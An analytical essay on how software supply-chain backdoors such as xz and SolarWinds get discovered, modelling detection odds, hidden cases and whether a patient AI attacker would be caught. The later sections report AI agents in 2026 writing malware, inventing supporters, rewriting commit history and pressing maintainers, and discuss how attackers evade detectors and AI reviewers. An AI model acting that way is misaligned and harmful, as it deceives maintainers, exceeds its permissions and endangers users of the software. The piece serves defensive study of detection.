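*p* is the product of the chances of several steps. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that somebody sees the symptom on a given day, a 1 in 100 chance that this person looks into it, and a 1 in 10 chance that they find the cause. Then *p* is 1 in 100,000. Finding the cause was difficult for xz. An ordinary profiler was too coarse, and the backdoor interfered with debuggers, so Freund used an Intel feature that records the exact path a program takes. He had used it only a handful of times before, and he worried that people who start programming today have much more to learn before they can do such work.

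With *p* at 1 in 100,000, the model gives these results:

| Machines | Daily chance of discovery | Mean wait | Chance of discovery within 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | about 1,000 days | 6% |
| 1,000 | 1% | about 100 days | 45% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | about 10 days | 99.8% |

The last column matters for xz because about 60 days separated the first backdoored version from Ubuntu's April release. People who run test versions can find an attack during this period, before it reaches most servers. Torvalds was right to be confident if xz had the equivalent of 10,000 such machines, but if it had only 100, Schneier was right that the discovery was a fluke.

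The xz backdoor was found after 33 days. The chance of finding it by then is only 3% with 100 machines, and the chance of it staying hidden that long is only 4% with 10,000. The middle row fits better, and it gives roughly even odds of finding the backdoor in time. But one case is very little evidence, and these odds apply only to a backdoor as noticeable as this one. If the attackers had made *p* a hundred times smaller by speeding up the backdoor, 10,000 machines would have done no better than the 100 in the table.

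*n* is also easy to overestimate, because it includes only machines on which the attack has a visible effect. The xz backdoor went only into builds made for certain systems with one particular compiler and linker. *n* was tiny for the ASUS backdoor, because it had a visible effect on very few of the computers it reached.

### When observers are not independent

A problem hidden on one machine is often hidden on others that run the same software. According to Freund's announcement, the xz backdoor stayed inactive if it found a setting normally present when a program is started from a terminal, or settings used to trace how libraries load. Developers who examined sshd in the usual way would therefore all have seen a healthy program, however many of them looked. Administrators could also all attribute the processor use to the constant login attempts from the internet.

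A shared blind spot limits how much additional observers can help. Suppose some common feature has a 40% chance of hiding an attack from all of them. With 10,000 machines, the chance of discovery within 60 days falls from 99.8% to about 60%. With a million machines, it is still 60%.

Wrongly dismissing an alert can also make the next person less likely to recognize the attack. 3CX's customers read on its forum that the alerts were probably false. Fedora's packagers reported the Valgrind errors to Jia Tan, who used the report to hide the backdoor better. The Justice Department ended its inquiry into the strange Orion traffic without an answer in July 2020 and bought the product a month later, according to the Wired report that Schneier quotes. The purchase suggests that the inquiry had left the department too confident in Orion.

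The model also doesn't account for observers helping one another. At least three users helped expose the event-stream attack, and perhaps none of them would have managed it alone. They could combine their observations because the discussion was public, which may be a stronger argument for openness than the hope that somebody will read the code.

In the SolarWinds case, the evidence stayed with separate organisations. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that each company and agency had only a slice of it and that only the attackers knew everything they had done. Comparing the three earlier investigations of unexplained problems on Orion servers might have exposed the backdoor in October 2020, two months sooner, while a fourth victim with such a problem would probably have added little.

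## What known cases can say about undiscovered ones

Every published figure for how long attacks stay hidden comes from attacks that were eventually discovered. The figures range from hours to years, partly because researchers chose different start and end points. Researchers can estimate what a list of known cases leaves out, but none of their methods yields a count of hidden supply-chain compromises.

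### Published times, from hours to years

Mandiant's median of 14 days covers targeted break-ins of every kind. Studies of malicious packages are closer to supply-chain compromise. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (Ohm, Plate and colleagues, 2020) analysed 174 malicious packages from npm, PyPI and RubyGems, Ruby's registry. *Towards Measuring Supply Chain Attacks on Package Managers for Interpreted Languages* (Duan and colleagues, 2020) scanned more than a million packages in the same registries. It found 339 previously unreported malicious packages and studied them together with 312 that others had already reported.

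In *A Difference Without a Distinction*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) reconstructed 12 attacks in which someone used stolen credentials to publish poisoned versions of existing packages. PyPI (2025) reported how fast its staff handled malware reports. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) covers accidental flaws instead of malware.

| Source | Sample | Clock | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Break-ins investigated in 2025 | Attacker's arrival at the victim to detection | median 14 days |
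| Ohm and colleagues | 174 packages, 2015–2019 | Upload to public advisory | median 67 days, mean 209, longest 1,216 |
| Duan and colleagues | 651 packages known by 2019 | Time in the registry | 20% lasted over 400 days and had over 1,000 downloads |
| Santos-Grueiro | 41 releases, 2018–2026 | Publication to removal | median 3.1 hours, longest known 2.5 days |
| PyPI | Over 2,000 reports in 2025 | Report to response | 66% within 4 hours, 92% within 24 |
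| *Original Sin of npm* | Accidental flaws in npm packages | First flawed release to publication of the flaw | median about 71 months |

The drop from 67 days to 3.1 hours is not a reliable measure of improvement, because the two studies counted different attacks. In Ohm's sample, 61% of the packages imitated the name of an existing one and depended on somebody making a typing mistake. Santos-Grueiro's cases are malicious releases of established packages such as Axios, which many computers install at once. Duan and colleagues had already found that popular malicious packages tended to last fewer days. Obscure ones can still last for years. *CHASE* (2026) mentions a package that stole Amazon cloud credentials and stayed on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024, with 37,100 downloads.

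Even for a single attack, the measured time depends on when counting starts. For the poisoned LiteLLM releases of March 2026, PyPI (2026) gives 1 hour 19 minutes from upload to the first report and another 1 hour 12 minutes until it quarantined the package. PyPI's yearly statistics cover only the second period. Removal doesn't always end the danger. *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem* (2023) found that 72% of malicious packages lingered long after their discovery, partly because mirrors, which are copies of the registry, had not yet removed them.

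Some samples also contain too many short or long cases. PyPI left seven response times of more than 14 days out of its 2023 analysis (*Inbound Malware Volume Report*, 2023). That is reasonable for judging a typical day's work, but the longest cases matter most to anyone asking what remains hidden. Ohm's sample probably contains too many long cases. The researchers identified 469 malicious packages but could obtain the code of only 174, often from outdated mirrors. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *OSS Malicious Package Analysis in the Wild* that mirrors often miss packages that the registry removes quickly.

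Mandiant's median dwell time can change even if defenders' skill doesn't. Espionage groups made up 16% of the hacking groups Mandiant observed in 2025, up from 8% the year before, while the share of financially motivated groups fell from 55% to 41%. Espionage groups stay longer, so a larger share of them raises the median.

The 71 months for accidental flaws may be the best comparison for a supply-chain attack in which the attacker plants a weakness that looks like an ordinary programming mistake and never uses it. Such a weakness might last as long as a genuine mistake does.

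### Attacks that have not surfaced yet

Survivorship bias is the error of drawing conclusions from only the known cases. Zhou and colleagues gathered 23,425 malicious packages and, to avoid false accusations, counted a package as malicious only if its registry had removed it. Most of the packages reused familiar code, which the researchers suggested was a sign that today's defences work well. But they also wrote that sophisticated attack behaviours "have yet to emerge or be detected". They cannot tell from their data whether such attacks are absent or merely undetected, because a package that nobody recognised as malicious could not enter the collection.

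Right truncation leaves out of a dataset every case not yet discovered when the data were gathered. It excludes slow discoveries far more often than fast ones. Suppose 100 easily noticed attacks and 100 well-hidden ones begin at a steady rate over five years. The easily noticed attacks take a month to discover on average, and the well-hidden ones take ten years. Each attack has a constant chance of discovery per day, so the times to discovery follow an exponential distribution.

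An attack that began *s* years before the end of the study, with a mean wait of *m* years, has a chance of 1 − exp(−*s*/*m*) of being known by then. Averaging this over a study of *T* years gives the share of attacks that are known at the end:

1 − (*m*/*T*) × (1 − exp(−*T*/*m*))

The share discovered is 98% for the easily noticed attacks and 1 − 2 × (1 − exp(−0.5)), or 21%, for the well-hidden ones. Those 21 well-hidden attacks took about 1.5 years to discover on average, rather than the ten-year average for all well-hidden attacks, because a well-hidden attack gets into the data only if it is found early. The 119 known attacks took about four months to discover on average, while the true average for all 200 is about five years.

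If the researchers look again five years later, they will know of 52 of the 100 well-hidden attacks, with an average dwell time of 3.3 years, even though neither the attacks nor the defences have changed. Figures for recent years therefore tend to look better than they will once the slow cases are discovered. No supply-chain compromise that began in December 2021 can yet have a recorded dwell time of more than five years, though the Crypto AG operation lasted for decades.

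The count of 21 known attacks is not enough to work out how many are still hidden. The table shows four very different situations that would all produce about 21 known attacks after five years.

| True mean time to discovery | Attacks that began | Mean time among the known ones | Still hidden | Discovered in the next five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 33 | 1.1 years | 12 | 11 |
| 10 years | 100 | 1.5 years | 79 | 31 |
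| 20 years | 185 | 1.6 years | 164 | 36 |
| 50 years | 440 | 1.6 years | 419 | 40 |

The researchers would see only the third column, and with 21 cases, chance alone could produce differences of that size. Once the true mean time to discovery is much longer than the study, the observed mean approaches a third of the study's length, however well hidden the attacks are. The problem is harder with real attacks, whose chance of discovery may fall as organisations delete old logs. Some will never be discovered because a programmer unknowingly removes the malicious code.

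### Searching again with new knowledge

Old records can reveal attacks that nobody recognised at the time. In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) used such records to find zero-day attacks, which exploit a flaw before its public disclosure. They used Symantec's public descriptions to find malware that exploited flaws disclosed by 2011, then looked up the digests of the malware files in download records from 11 million computers. If a file appeared in those records before the flaw it exploited was disclosed, they had found a zero-day attack.

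"Before We Knew It", a 2012 paper, identified 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, 11 of which had not previously been known as zero-days. This is good evidence that contemporary lists of attacks can miss more than half of those that later become recognisable. The attacks lasted 312 days on average before disclosure and ranged from 19 days to 30 months, but the records covered only four years, so no attack could appear to have lasted longer. The method can also find an attack only if the flaw has since been disclosed and the files used to exploit it have since been identified as malicious. The hunts for supply-chain compromises after the SolarWinds discovery had the same limit, since investigators first needed a sign to look for.

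Researchers can scan a registry with a new detector without relying on old records. Other people had reported 15 malicious packages on RubyGems before Duan and colleagues scanned it and found 291 more. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) reports that a recent three-month test on PyPI found 219 malicious packages that were missing from two major public databases. PyPI's staff confirmed and removed all 219.

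Such scans establish a minimum number of attacks that the lists missed. They cannot give the total, because researchers build detectors from malware they already know. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) illustrates the problem with exposed passwords and keys in web applications. The researchers found 194, including 27 that all nine scanners missed and that they found only by hand. The true total may be higher, because the manual search could have missed some too.

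### Estimates from overlapping finds

Biologists estimate the number of frogs in a pond by catching and marking some, releasing them, and counting how many marked frogs turn up in a second catch. Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, considers using this method, called capture-recapture, for undiscovered software flaws. Suppose the first catch is 41 frogs and the second is 62, of which 6 are marked. If the second catch is typical of the pond, the total is about

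41 × 62 / 6 ≈ 424.

A correction for small samples reduces this to 377. The method assumes that every frog is equally likely to be caught, that marking does not affect the second catch, and that the population stays the same between the two catches.

For malicious packages, two independently compiled lists could serve as the two catches. Zhou and colleagues counted the overlaps between ten lists, but the formula gives absurd results with their numbers. The GitHub Advisory list had 179 packages and Ohm's had 4,953 by then, with 102 in common, which implies a total of about 8,700. Zhou and colleagues had already collected almost three times that many. The Mal-PyPI and Tianwen lists had 2,915 and 3,201 packages but only 6 in common, which implies a total of 1.56 million.

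The lists are not independent. Academic collections often copy packages from industry reports, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Lists that concentrate on different registries hardly overlap, which makes the estimate too high.

Even if the lists were independent, the formula would underestimate the total when some attacks are harder to find than others. Suppose 100 easy attacks each have a 50% chance of being on each of two lists, and 100 hard ones have a 1% chance. Each list contains about 51 attacks and the two share about 25, so the formula gives a total of 104 instead of 200, omitting nearly all the hard attacks. Geer describes a remedy from earlier research, which is to group flaws by difficulty and make a separate estimate for each group. This works only if every group includes some flaws that more than one person has found.

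Two parties very rarely discover the same major supply-chain compromise independently, because the first discovery usually ends the search. After Andres Freund announced the xz backdoor, nobody else could discover it independently. The CCleaner compromise is an exception, since Morphisec and Cisco apparently found it separately. It is also unclear what counts as one case. Ohm's largest group of related packages had 36 members, published in two bursts, and could be counted as 36 attacks or one.

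In a related method, software testers use the number of things found exactly once to estimate the chance that the next test will reveal something new. *STADS* (2018) explains that the resulting guarantee covers only flaws the testing tool can detect. The guarantee therefore does not cover a backdoor that stays inactive during testing.

### Planted flaws

Researchers can also plant flaws and count how many the defenders catch, which *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) lists among the ways to estimate what testers miss. If reviewers catch 80 of 100 planted backdoors and 8 real ones in the same period, the estimated total of real ones is about 10. This assumes that planted backdoors are as hard to find as real ones, but they may be easier to find, since an experimenter is unlikely to spend two years earning a maintainer's trust, as Jia Tan did. If reviewers catch only 8% of real backdoors, the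 total is about 100.

The best-known trial of this kind caused a scandal. In August 2020, University of Minnesota researchers used false identities to send deliberately flawed patches to Linux kernel developers, according to HotHardware's *Linux Technical Advisory Board Issues Findings On UMN's Shady Kernel Conundrum*. They called them "hypocrite commits" and wrote a paper about them. The news site LWN, quoted in Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*, counted five patches from two invented accounts. The Linux Foundation, which supports kernel development, and its advisory board asked the researchers to disclose all the flawed patches and withdraw the paper.

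The Linux Technical Advisory Board's later review found that none of the deliberately flawed code had reached the main version of Linux, according to TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches*. In its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021), the University of Minnesota confirmed these findings with one small exception and apologised for the "inappropriately designed" project.

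The outcome is weak evidence of how many flaws reviewers miss. A patch can stay out of the kernel without a reviewer spotting the flaw, for example because its author withdraws it. Even if reviewers had caught all five, the sample is very small. If each flawed patch had a 45% chance of getting through, there would still be about a 1 in 20 chance that all five would fail.

A larger trial would face an ethical problem as well as a statistical one. A trial run without the maintainers' permission wastes volunteers' time and puts users at risk, but maintainers who know about a trial may review more carefully than usual. *The TAB report on the UMN affair* notes that the board proposed working with researchers on a guide to good practice. Even a perfect trial would measure only the share of attacks that reviewers catch. Estimating the number of hidden backdoors from that share also requires knowing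 how many attackers have tried.

### The opposite mistake

The gaps in the data do not show that many compromises are hidden. In the table of four situations, 12 hidden attacks fit the known cases about as well as 419 do. Most of the newly found packages that prove the lists incomplete are unlike SolarWinds or xz. Duan and colleagues found one new malicious package for roughly every 3,900 they scanned. About three quarters of all the information-stealing malicious packages in their study took only less sensitive details, such as usernames and internet addresses.

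The Minnesota affair also shows that suspicion can exceed the evidence. In April 2021 the kernel developer Greg Kroah-Hartman asked others to stop accepting the university's patches and to review all its earlier ones. The university had sent nearly 400 bug fixes since 2018, and after the deception any of them might have contained a planted flaw. In its first statement, reproduced in *A statement on the UMN mess* (Corbet, 2021), the advisory board said that the vast majority of the patches seemed to have been sent in good faith. When Anthropic widened the search of its AI test records, it likewise found nothing else as serious as the incidents it already knew about.

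Later discoveries can partly test how many compromises remain hidden. If 79 or more well-hidden attacks remained after the first five years, at least 31 of them should surface over the next five, compared with 11 if only 12 remained. A steady series of newly discovered old compromises would therefore be evidence that many remained hidden. So far, such discoveries have been occasional, like that of the long-unused backdoor in the Magento extensions. That weakens the case for a large number of moderately well-hidden compromises. It is much weaker evidence against a large number that would take 50 years to discover, since even 419 of those would produce only about eight discoveries a year.

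## Would a careful, patient AI attacker be caught?

Andres Freund thought that if the xz backdoor had been fast enough, defenders would most likely have found it only by investigating a break-in that used it. A pessimistic argument extends this reasoning to AI:

1. Side effects or mistakes exposed many of the known attackers.
2. A capable AI could test its code more thoroughly than they did, wait longer and act less often.
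3. The signs that exposed past attackers would therefore be weaker, and defenders would notice them later or not at all.

In Techdirt's *Why Powerful But Hard To Detect Backdoors Could Become A Routine Problem*, Glyn Moody draws on a post from the site Fastcode. According to the post, language models can write the kind of useful patches that earned Jia Tan a maintainer's trust, invent more convincing supporters and help build better backdoors. Moody worries more about speed and scale than about patience, because an attacker could prepare in weeks what once took years and target dozens of projects at once.

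Some readers of the article replied that language models wrote poor code and could not keep up a consistent story. In September 2025, chris_se (2025), a commenter on the news site LWN, wrote in *"AI" alarmism* that the models of the time were very far from managing an attack like the one on xz. Events in 2026 removed much of that doubt. An agent running Claude Mythos 5 wrote malware, invented a supporter and, according to The Hacker News, rewrote the history of its code changes when challenged. But it kept this up for 34 hours, while the xz attack took two years.

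### How far more care would help

Side effects or mistakes exposed the attackers in four of the 13 cases compared earlier, actions they needed to take in five, routine checks in three and a leak in one. More care might also have helped the attackers in some of the other nine cases. The SolarWinds attackers may not have needed to register a second phone, and the NetSarang backdoor could have contacted its server less often than every eight hours. Care would have helped the Codecov attackers least, because any change to the script would have altered its checksum.

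If careful human attackers have escaped notice, the list also understates how well care works.

There is better evidence that quieter code is harder to catch. In *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 tools on 6,420 malicious and 7,288 harmless npm packages. About 80% of the malware didn't try to evade detection. On average, the tools detected only about 52% of the malware that checked whether it was running in a test environment. One tool's performance fell from 87% to 39% between 2021 and 2023 because attackers had switched to very small amounts of code that looked statistically like ordinary packages, not because they had found cleverer disguises.

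An attacker who tested more would find and remove many side effects. A trial on Fedora, for example, could have revealed the xz backdoor's memory errors to its author. If a fault appears on 1 in 50 computer setups, an attacker who tries the code on 500 different setups will almost certainly see it. If it appears on 1 in 10,000, the same tests will miss it 95% of the time, but it will still show up on about 100 machines if a million install the program.

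An attacker also cannot test a backdoor against software that does not exist yet. Node.js added the warning that exposed event-stream after the attacker had published the malicious code. Waiting makes this problem worse, because the software around a backdoor keeps changing. Within weeks of the xz backdoor's release, a planned change to systemd was about to close the backdoor's route into the login program. An attacker who waits for years must either accept that the backdoor may stop working or maintain it, which means more code changes for somebody to question.

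### Persistent but careless

The AI agents that attacked real projects in 2026 were trying to finish hacking exercises, so they had little reason to be patient. A longer episode began at Fedora on 7 April 2026, when something started using a contributor's account to file and reassign bug reports and send code to several projects. AI Beat (2026) reports that about seven weeks passed before somebody noticed suspicious changes and reported them.

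The Fedora account was not careful. According to Linuxiac's *Fedora Account Compromise Raises AI Agent Supply Chain Concerns*, it closed bug reports for components it did not own, sometimes with comments that only repeated the original report. It also submitted incorrect fixes and answered objections with more machine-written arguments until a maintainer gave in. The account's owner said somebody had stolen the login. Martin Kolman, a maintainer of Fedora's installer, did not claim this was an attack, but the blog Tutorial of Life (2026) quotes him warning that an automated attempt to repeat the xz attack might look very similar.

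Later models may be less reckless, either because they attack less often or because they attack as often but hide it better. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) offers evidence that they attack less often. The company gave its models very hard hacking tasks and placed tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those targets in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. But when the UK AI Security Institute simulated supply-chain attacks with the same two model families, GPT-6 Astra made far more attempts. A model that resists one kind of temptation may therefore still give in to another.

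Neither test measured how well a model would hide a backdoor over months. But OpenAI rates Astra as able to find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Such a model could presumably debug a backdoor better than the xz attackers did. A backdoor would also be less necessary, because the model could break into many targets directly.

### Broad, narrow and dormant attacks

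In the earlier model of many observers, the daily chance of discovery is roughly the number of machines (*n*) times the daily chance per machine (*p*), as long as that product is small. An attacker who makes *p* ten times smaller but reaches ten times as many machines is therefore about as likely to be discovered on any given day as before.

| Attack | Machines | Daily chance per machine | Mean wait for discovery |
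|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | about 10 days |
| Quieter and broader | 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 10 days |
| Quieter, with the same reach | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 100 days |
| Quieter and narrow | 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 27 years |
| Silent for a year, then as at the start | 10,000 | 0, then 1 in 100,000 | about 375 days |

Wide access is therefore a handicap for an attacker who uses all of it. But an attacker can keep *n* small by staying silent on most machines, as the ASUS backdoor did. An AI attacker could copy that design without being a very advanced model.

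Every attacker must eventually act and risk discovery, but how reassuring that is depends on what the attacker wants. A spy has to return repeatedly. If each visit has a 2% chance of leading to discovery, ten visits carry an 18% risk and 100 visits an 87% risk. An attacker who wants to disable thousands of servers in one afternoon needs to act only once, and discovery ten days later would be too late. Staying inactive for a year also gives a backdoor time to spread from test versions of Linux to the stable versions that most servers run.

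An attacker also has to act visibly to gain a maintainer's powers, long before any backdoor exists. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* found that Jia Tan's commit times, size of changes and growing influence over the code all looked anomalous in the later stages of the attack. The researchers also grouped Jia Tan's comments by writing style and found signs of two different people. An AI could easily keep regular hours and a single writing style, but it would still have to gain influence over a project to take control of it.

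*Beneath the Mask* (2025) describes an attempt to make searching for such traces routine. Its query of contribution data flagged the xz attacker along with about 0.2% of the users it checked. At that rate, a search of 100,000 contributors would flag about 200, few enough for people to review. But the researchers already knew what kind of attacker they were looking for, which made the test easier.

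### When copies repeat a mistake

An AI attacker can run many copies of itself, but those copies may share habits, such as hiding data in the same way or making the same error in handling memory. Once investigators recognise one of these habits in a backdoor, they can search for it in other software.

Suppose an attacker plants 20 backdoors in different projects, and each has a 5% chance of discovery in a year. The chance that somebody finds at least one that year is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, compared with 5% for an attacker with a single backdoor. If all 20 share a recognisable flaw, that one discovery could end the whole campaign. The dozens of simultaneous attacks Moody describes are therefore alarming, but it is reassuring that running them together makes a first discovery much more likely.

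This objection is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The attacker could tell each copy to work differently, or use several models. Shared habits can also hurt the defenders, because a model that reviews code containing a backdoor it wrote may miss the same things it missed when writing it. Using several models to review the code should help. *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped* (Smith, 2026) reports little agreement between models, but it looked at ordinary bugs, and low overlap can also mean that some of the reported bugs were not real.

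### How well AI finds planted backdoors

Defenders can use capable models too. *PRWeaver* (Wang, Cheng and Xie, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 208 attacks planted in ten real software projects. AI agents built each attack and split it into pieces that looked harmless separately. The researchers confirmed that each attack worked when complete and failed if any piece was missing.

The best of six systems, Claude Code with the model Sonnet 4.6, caught 79% of the attacks when each arrived as one change. Splitting the attack into separate changes made no difference. The detection rate fell to 66% when 16 genuine, harmless changes came between the pieces, and to 69% when each change combined a piece of the attack with genuine work under a plausible description of both.

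How the reviewer receives the code matters more. With 24 harmless changes in between, three systems caught 50 to 60% of attacks when they reviewed each change separately, but only 16 to 22% when they reviewed everything at once. Giving a model a whole release to review at once is therefore a poor defence.

In one planted attack, two changes let a thief keep using a stolen "trust this browser" cookie after the owner had changed the password. The reviewer described both changes correctly but judged them a deliberate compromise between security and convenience. A human reviewer might well have reached the same conclusion. *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (2026) reports that participants at an industry meeting said the intent behind a single change is very hard to judge, because a harmful change can look like an honest mistake.

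Compiled programs are harder still to check, because compilation removes the names and structure that make source code readable. For *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries* (2026), Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues planted fairly obvious backdoors in open-source network programs and gave AI agents only the compiled files and standard analysis tools. One model found a hidden command channel in a web server within five minutes. In another test, Claude Opus 4.6 found the function that ran an attacker's commands, but treated it as a normal part of the program and did not investigate further.

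Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, the results page for the same benchmark, lists Gemini 3.1 Pro and a version of GPT-5.2 Codex as the two models with the best balance between detection and false alarms. Gemini 3.1 Pro is in the first row for compiled programs below.

| What the AI examined | Backdoors or malware caught | False alarms on clean code |
|---|---|---|
| Source code, attack in one change | 79% | not reported |
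| Source code, pieces among 16 harmless changes | 66% | not reported |
| Source code, 24 harmless changes reviewed together with the attack | 16–22% | not reported |
| Compiled programs, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49% | 17% |
| Compiled programs, GPT-5.2 Codex | 46% | 0% |
| npm packages, best AI tool | 94% | about 1.5% |

The last row comes from Guo and colleagues' comparison, with the false-alarm rate calculated from their published figures. The winning tool, IntelGuard, retrieved reports of known malware for the model to compare with the package. Another tool used the same model but judged the code alone, and the share of malware it caught was 49 percentage points lower. This is encouraging for detecting ordinary malware, but less so for a new kind of attack, for which no earlier report exists.

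False alarms matter because backdoors are so rare. In the earlier example of 100,000 releases, ten of them poisoned, a tool with a 49% detection rate and a 17% false-alarm rate would flag about five poisoned releases and 17,000 clean ones, or roughly 3,500 false alarms for each real find. Grabowski and colleagues think a practical tool needs a false-alarm rate below 0.001%. The 0% in the table isn't enough to establish a rate that low, because the benchmark has only 33 tasks, and it would take about 300,000 clean files without one false alarm to be reasonably confident.

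These figures probably understate what defenders can do at the end of 2026. The source-code tests mostly used small, cheap models, and the best results on compiled programs came from models released by February. But attackers can use newer models too, so better scores on fixed tests will not by themselves mean that more attackers are caught.

### What AI review has already found

Detectors have shown encouraging results against ordinary malware outside the laboratory. In *One Detector Fits All* (2025), a machine-learning detector scanned 91,949 PyPI packages over 37 days. It found about 2.5 malicious packages a day and raised only two false alarms a day for people to check. *PyFEX* (2026) reported 222 packages as malicious, and users had already downloaded them 91,648 times. In eight of the ten false alarms examined, the AI had explained the package's behaviour correctly but still classified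 it as malicious.

AI has also caught malware that older tools missed. *Reversing at Scale* (Quintero, Bennett and Tarter, 2025) describes one day on which VirusTotal's AI analysed 9,981 new files for Apple devices. It found several malicious programs that no antivirus product had flagged, and helped correct 30 false alarms by those products. In another case, a developer asked an AI to inspect a project before he installed it, and the AI found a backdoor he had missed, disguised as test settings (The Executive Brief, *Roman Imankulov stopped an npm backdoor with an AI read-only scan*).

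Most of these attackers were not especially careful. For example, most of the 219 packages behind the results in *Cutting the Gordian Knot* imitated the names of popular ones. A better test would be an old backdoor that had survived years of human attention. AI is finding weaknesses in old code. Sabin (2026), in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*, reports that an OpenAI model discovered a serious flaw in PHP, the programming language behind many websites. Developers treated it as an ordinary bug. If somebody had planted such a flaw, the code alone might not show that it was deliberate, as Crypto AG's customers learned. AI review could therefore remove old backdoors without anybody recognising them as attacks.

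Compiled programs are also becoming easier to inspect. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI reverse engineering let researchers add a new feature to Slack* that the security company Intezer used AI to rebuild source code for Slack, Apple's Finder and a backdoor used by the hacking group Turla. FireEye inspected Orion's code only after every other lead had failed. If the work becomes cheap, a company could inspect an update before it had any reason to be suspicious.

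Attackers have begun to adapt to AI scanners. The security company Koi found a malicious npm package that had been available for two years and downloaded about 17,000 times. It contained a sentence, which the program never used, describing the code as legitimate and tested. Koi does not know whether this ever fooled an AI scanner, and the sentence also gave human investigators something odd to notice.

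### Checks that do not wait for a symptom

Freund needed a visible symptom, which a better attacker might not have given him. A routine comparison doesn't need a symptom, only a difference between two things that should match. Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026) say in *Not In My Git Yard* that people stopped known attempts to insert backdoors into open-source code "only by luck and manual review", and propose an automatic check called Lily.

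Lily runs each new version of a program on many generated inputs for ten minutes. It records the program's system calls, which are requests to the operating system, such as opening a file or starting another program. It raises an alarm if an input produces a combination of calls that is unusual for the new version and that the old version does not produce.

One of the tests used a real backdoor from 2011 in the file-transfer program vsFTPd, which gave full control of the server to anyone who entered a username containing ":)". Lily generated such a username, detected that the program opened a command line to the network, and narrowed 1,407 changed lines down to seven. Across all the tests, it caught backdoors in 90% of runs on single code changes, with a false-alarm rate of 0.2%, and in 83% of runs on whole releases, with a false-alarm rate of 4.3%.

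A careful attacker would look for gaps in Lily's checks. The generated inputs reached on average only about 32% of the changed lines, mostly because the projects' test programs were incomplete. For releases of the image library libpng, Lily caught the backdoor in only 31 of 80 runs. A backdoor like the one in xz, which responds only to data made with a secret key, would be very hard to trigger with generated inputs. Lily also compares each new version with the previous one, so a backdoor that it misses once becomes part of the baseline for the next check. Kokkonis and colleagues suggest giving randomly chosen runs more time, so that an attacker cannot know how thorough the next check will be.

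Independent rebuilding can expose an altered build on the day of release, however long the attacker planned to wait, because it doesn't require triggering the backdoor. Comparing release archives with the public repository has the same advantage. An AI attacker that expects both checks can put the whole backdoor in the source code, but then has to get it past reviewers. Evidence from *PRWeaver* suggests that reviewers should examine every change separately, with access to the project's history. Hiding that history from three AI systems lowered their detection rates by 4 to 11 percentage points.

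Requiring two people to approve each change would also have made the attempt on myNetwork harder, unless the second person was another of the agent's accounts. Participants in *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* regarded two-person approval as a foundation of security but acknowledged it is hard to scale. Many small projects have only one maintainer.

Keeping logs for a long time is the best way to catch an attacker who seldom acts. Suppose a backdoor contacts its operator once a year, and investigators learn on some random day what that contact looks like. An organisation that keeps its logs for 90 days has about a 25% chance of still having a record of the latest contact. One that keeps them for two years will have at least one such record if the backdoor has been there for a year and the logs cover the affected machine. The organisation also has to store the logs where an intruder on that machine cannot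 delete them, and search them again whenever a new attack becomes known.
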